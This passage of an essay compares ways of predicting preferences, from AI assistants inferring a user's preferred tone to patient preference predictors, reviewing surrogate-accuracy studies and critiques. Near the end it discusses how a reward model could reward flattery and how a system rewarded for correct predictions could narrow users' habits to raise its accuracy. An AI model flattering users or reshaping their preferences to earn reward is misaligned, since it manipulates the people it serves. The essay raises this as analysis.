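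The two assistants also differ when a user's taste changes. If a 60-year-old who liked formal replies comes to prefer casual ones, the assistant that uses age will be wrong from then on. The assistant that uses the latest choice has an 80% chance of being right again after one new choice. If it instead follows the majority of the last three choices, that chance is 30% after one new choice and 70% after two, so a longer memory helps only while the user's taste stays the same.

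One could argue that predicting a person's preference from their group, even correctly, isn't understanding the person. On this view, understanding what someone prefers requires a prediction that would have been different if their preference had been different, but a prediction based only on age is the same for everyone of that age, whatever they like.

One reply is that every prediction from limited data generalises from similar people. To guess whether a user who likes casual replies will enjoy a joke, an assistant has to know whether people who like casual replies tend to like jokes. The personalised model in PRISM-X describes each user as a mixture of components that all users share. On this view, an assistant that uses a person's past choices and one that uses their age both put the user in a class of similar people, and "people who chose as this user did" is just a narrower class than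 "people over 50".

I think the reply is right about how the predictions work, but it doesn't remove the difference in the table. A user can move to another class by choosing differently, but can't change their age. The difference is one of degree, though, and data about a user's own behavior don't always have this advantage. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, imagines a model that uses a patient's habit of ordering Chinese food and watching horror films to infer that the patient would refuse life support. The patient made those choices, but would probably have made the same ones if they had wanted life support.

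Group inference can also be unfair when it is accurate. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares it to criminal sentencing. A sentence should reflect what makes this offender likely to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do. The objection is strongest when the stakes are high and the person can't correct the prediction. It has much less force when a chatbot guesses a user's preferred tone, because a mistake is minor and the user can correct it. A developer could reasonably start with group averages in that case and let the user's own choices soon override them.

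### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Doctors face such a case when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. In most American states they turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right in about 68% of 19,526 predictions. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

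Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a rule based on surveys of the American public, with no information about the patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Relatives who had known the patient for years did no better as surrogates in the same scenarios, where they were right in 78.4% of cases. These scenarios were probably easier than those in the full set of studies.

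A study of stroke decisions suggests that relatives can even do worse. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 emergency patients who had come in for something other than a stroke, each along with someone who might have to decide for them. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often a person would be right if they always predicted the patients' most common answer.

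| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial that adapts as results arrive | 49% | 58% |

The comparison slightly favors the last column, because that column uses the same patients' answers. Still, the 96% isn't evidence that surrogates knew their patients, since almost everyone wanted the drug. On the adaptive trial, where opinion was divided and knowing the individual would have helped most, the surrogates did no better than guessing. Bryant and colleagues cite earlier studies in which surrogates often relied on their own preferences.

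In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would use group averages. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical treatments, record characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first machine-learning version, which used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographics, another used data of the kind found in medical records, and a third used richer personal information. All three predicted this more accurately than the people's own partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

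Critics object that such a predictor ignores the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A group-based predictor might predict that she would refuse tube feeding because most women like her would, even if her own writing showed that she would accept it. Earp and colleagues argue that, with enough personal data, a prediction could be valid even if the patient resembled no one else.

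That claim is too strong unless she wrote about tube feeding. Otherwise the model has to infer her wishes from her other writing, which it can do only by using what it has learned from other people. Marchegiani argues that if the patient's records contain relevant statements, the family should read them, with their dates and context, and that if they don't, the model's output will reflect population patterns while appearing to be the patient's own view. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds and quotes relevant passages.

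I find the second half of the dilemma more convincing than the first. Evidence can be relevant without being decisive. For example, a patient may have often written about fearing dependence but also about wanting to see their children grow up. A search tool leaves relatives to weigh such remarks, and relatives have a poor record of predicting what patients want. A model might weigh the remarks better, but showing this would require comparing it with a group-based predictor on the same patients.

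The accuracy figures so far don't settle how well models predict an individual patient's preferences. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices. But Cheng and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that such results came from people with similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether the models could predict individual differences. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest that interviews might allow about 85% accuracy, much better than most surrogates. That figure comes from Park's simulations of survey respondents, and is the model's accuracy divided by the respondents' own consistency. The model's actual accuracy was 69%, almost the same as the surrogates' 68%, though on very different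 questions.

Asking people in advance would avoid much of this, but Earp and colleagues report that too few people write instructions, despite decades of effort to persuade them. Those who write them can't anticipate every situation. Distinctive accuracy would therefore be very valuable here, although the average is hard to beat.

### What people would choose and what is good for them

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

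Supporters of prediction don't always want to predict the choice a patient would actually make. Earp and colleagues say they aim to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, and give the example of a patient who would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. But studies of accuracy compare predictions with the answers people actually give, so choosing the drug for this patient would count as an error even if it fit the patient's deeper values.

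The same gap exists for AI assistants. People in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, so a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would reward flattery. Perfect distinctive accuracy could make this worse, because the model would also predict which users respond most to flattery.

Accuracy can also rise because the user has changed. Sharadin warns that a system rewarded only for correct predictions can earn more reward by making people's preferences easier to predict. If someone chooses their usual option 80% of the time and departs from it unpredictably, no predictor can be right more than 80% of the time. If recommendations then narrow the person's habits until they choose that option 95% of the time, accuracy can rise to 95% without the system learning anything new about what they value.

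Setting predicted choices aside is also risky, because somebody then has to decide which choices express a person's real values. Few patients would object to a doctor discounting their fear of needles, but a user who keeps asking for short answers might well object to an assistant that gives long ones because its developer thinks they are more educational. Unlike the patient, though, the user can be told what the assistant has inferred and reject it.
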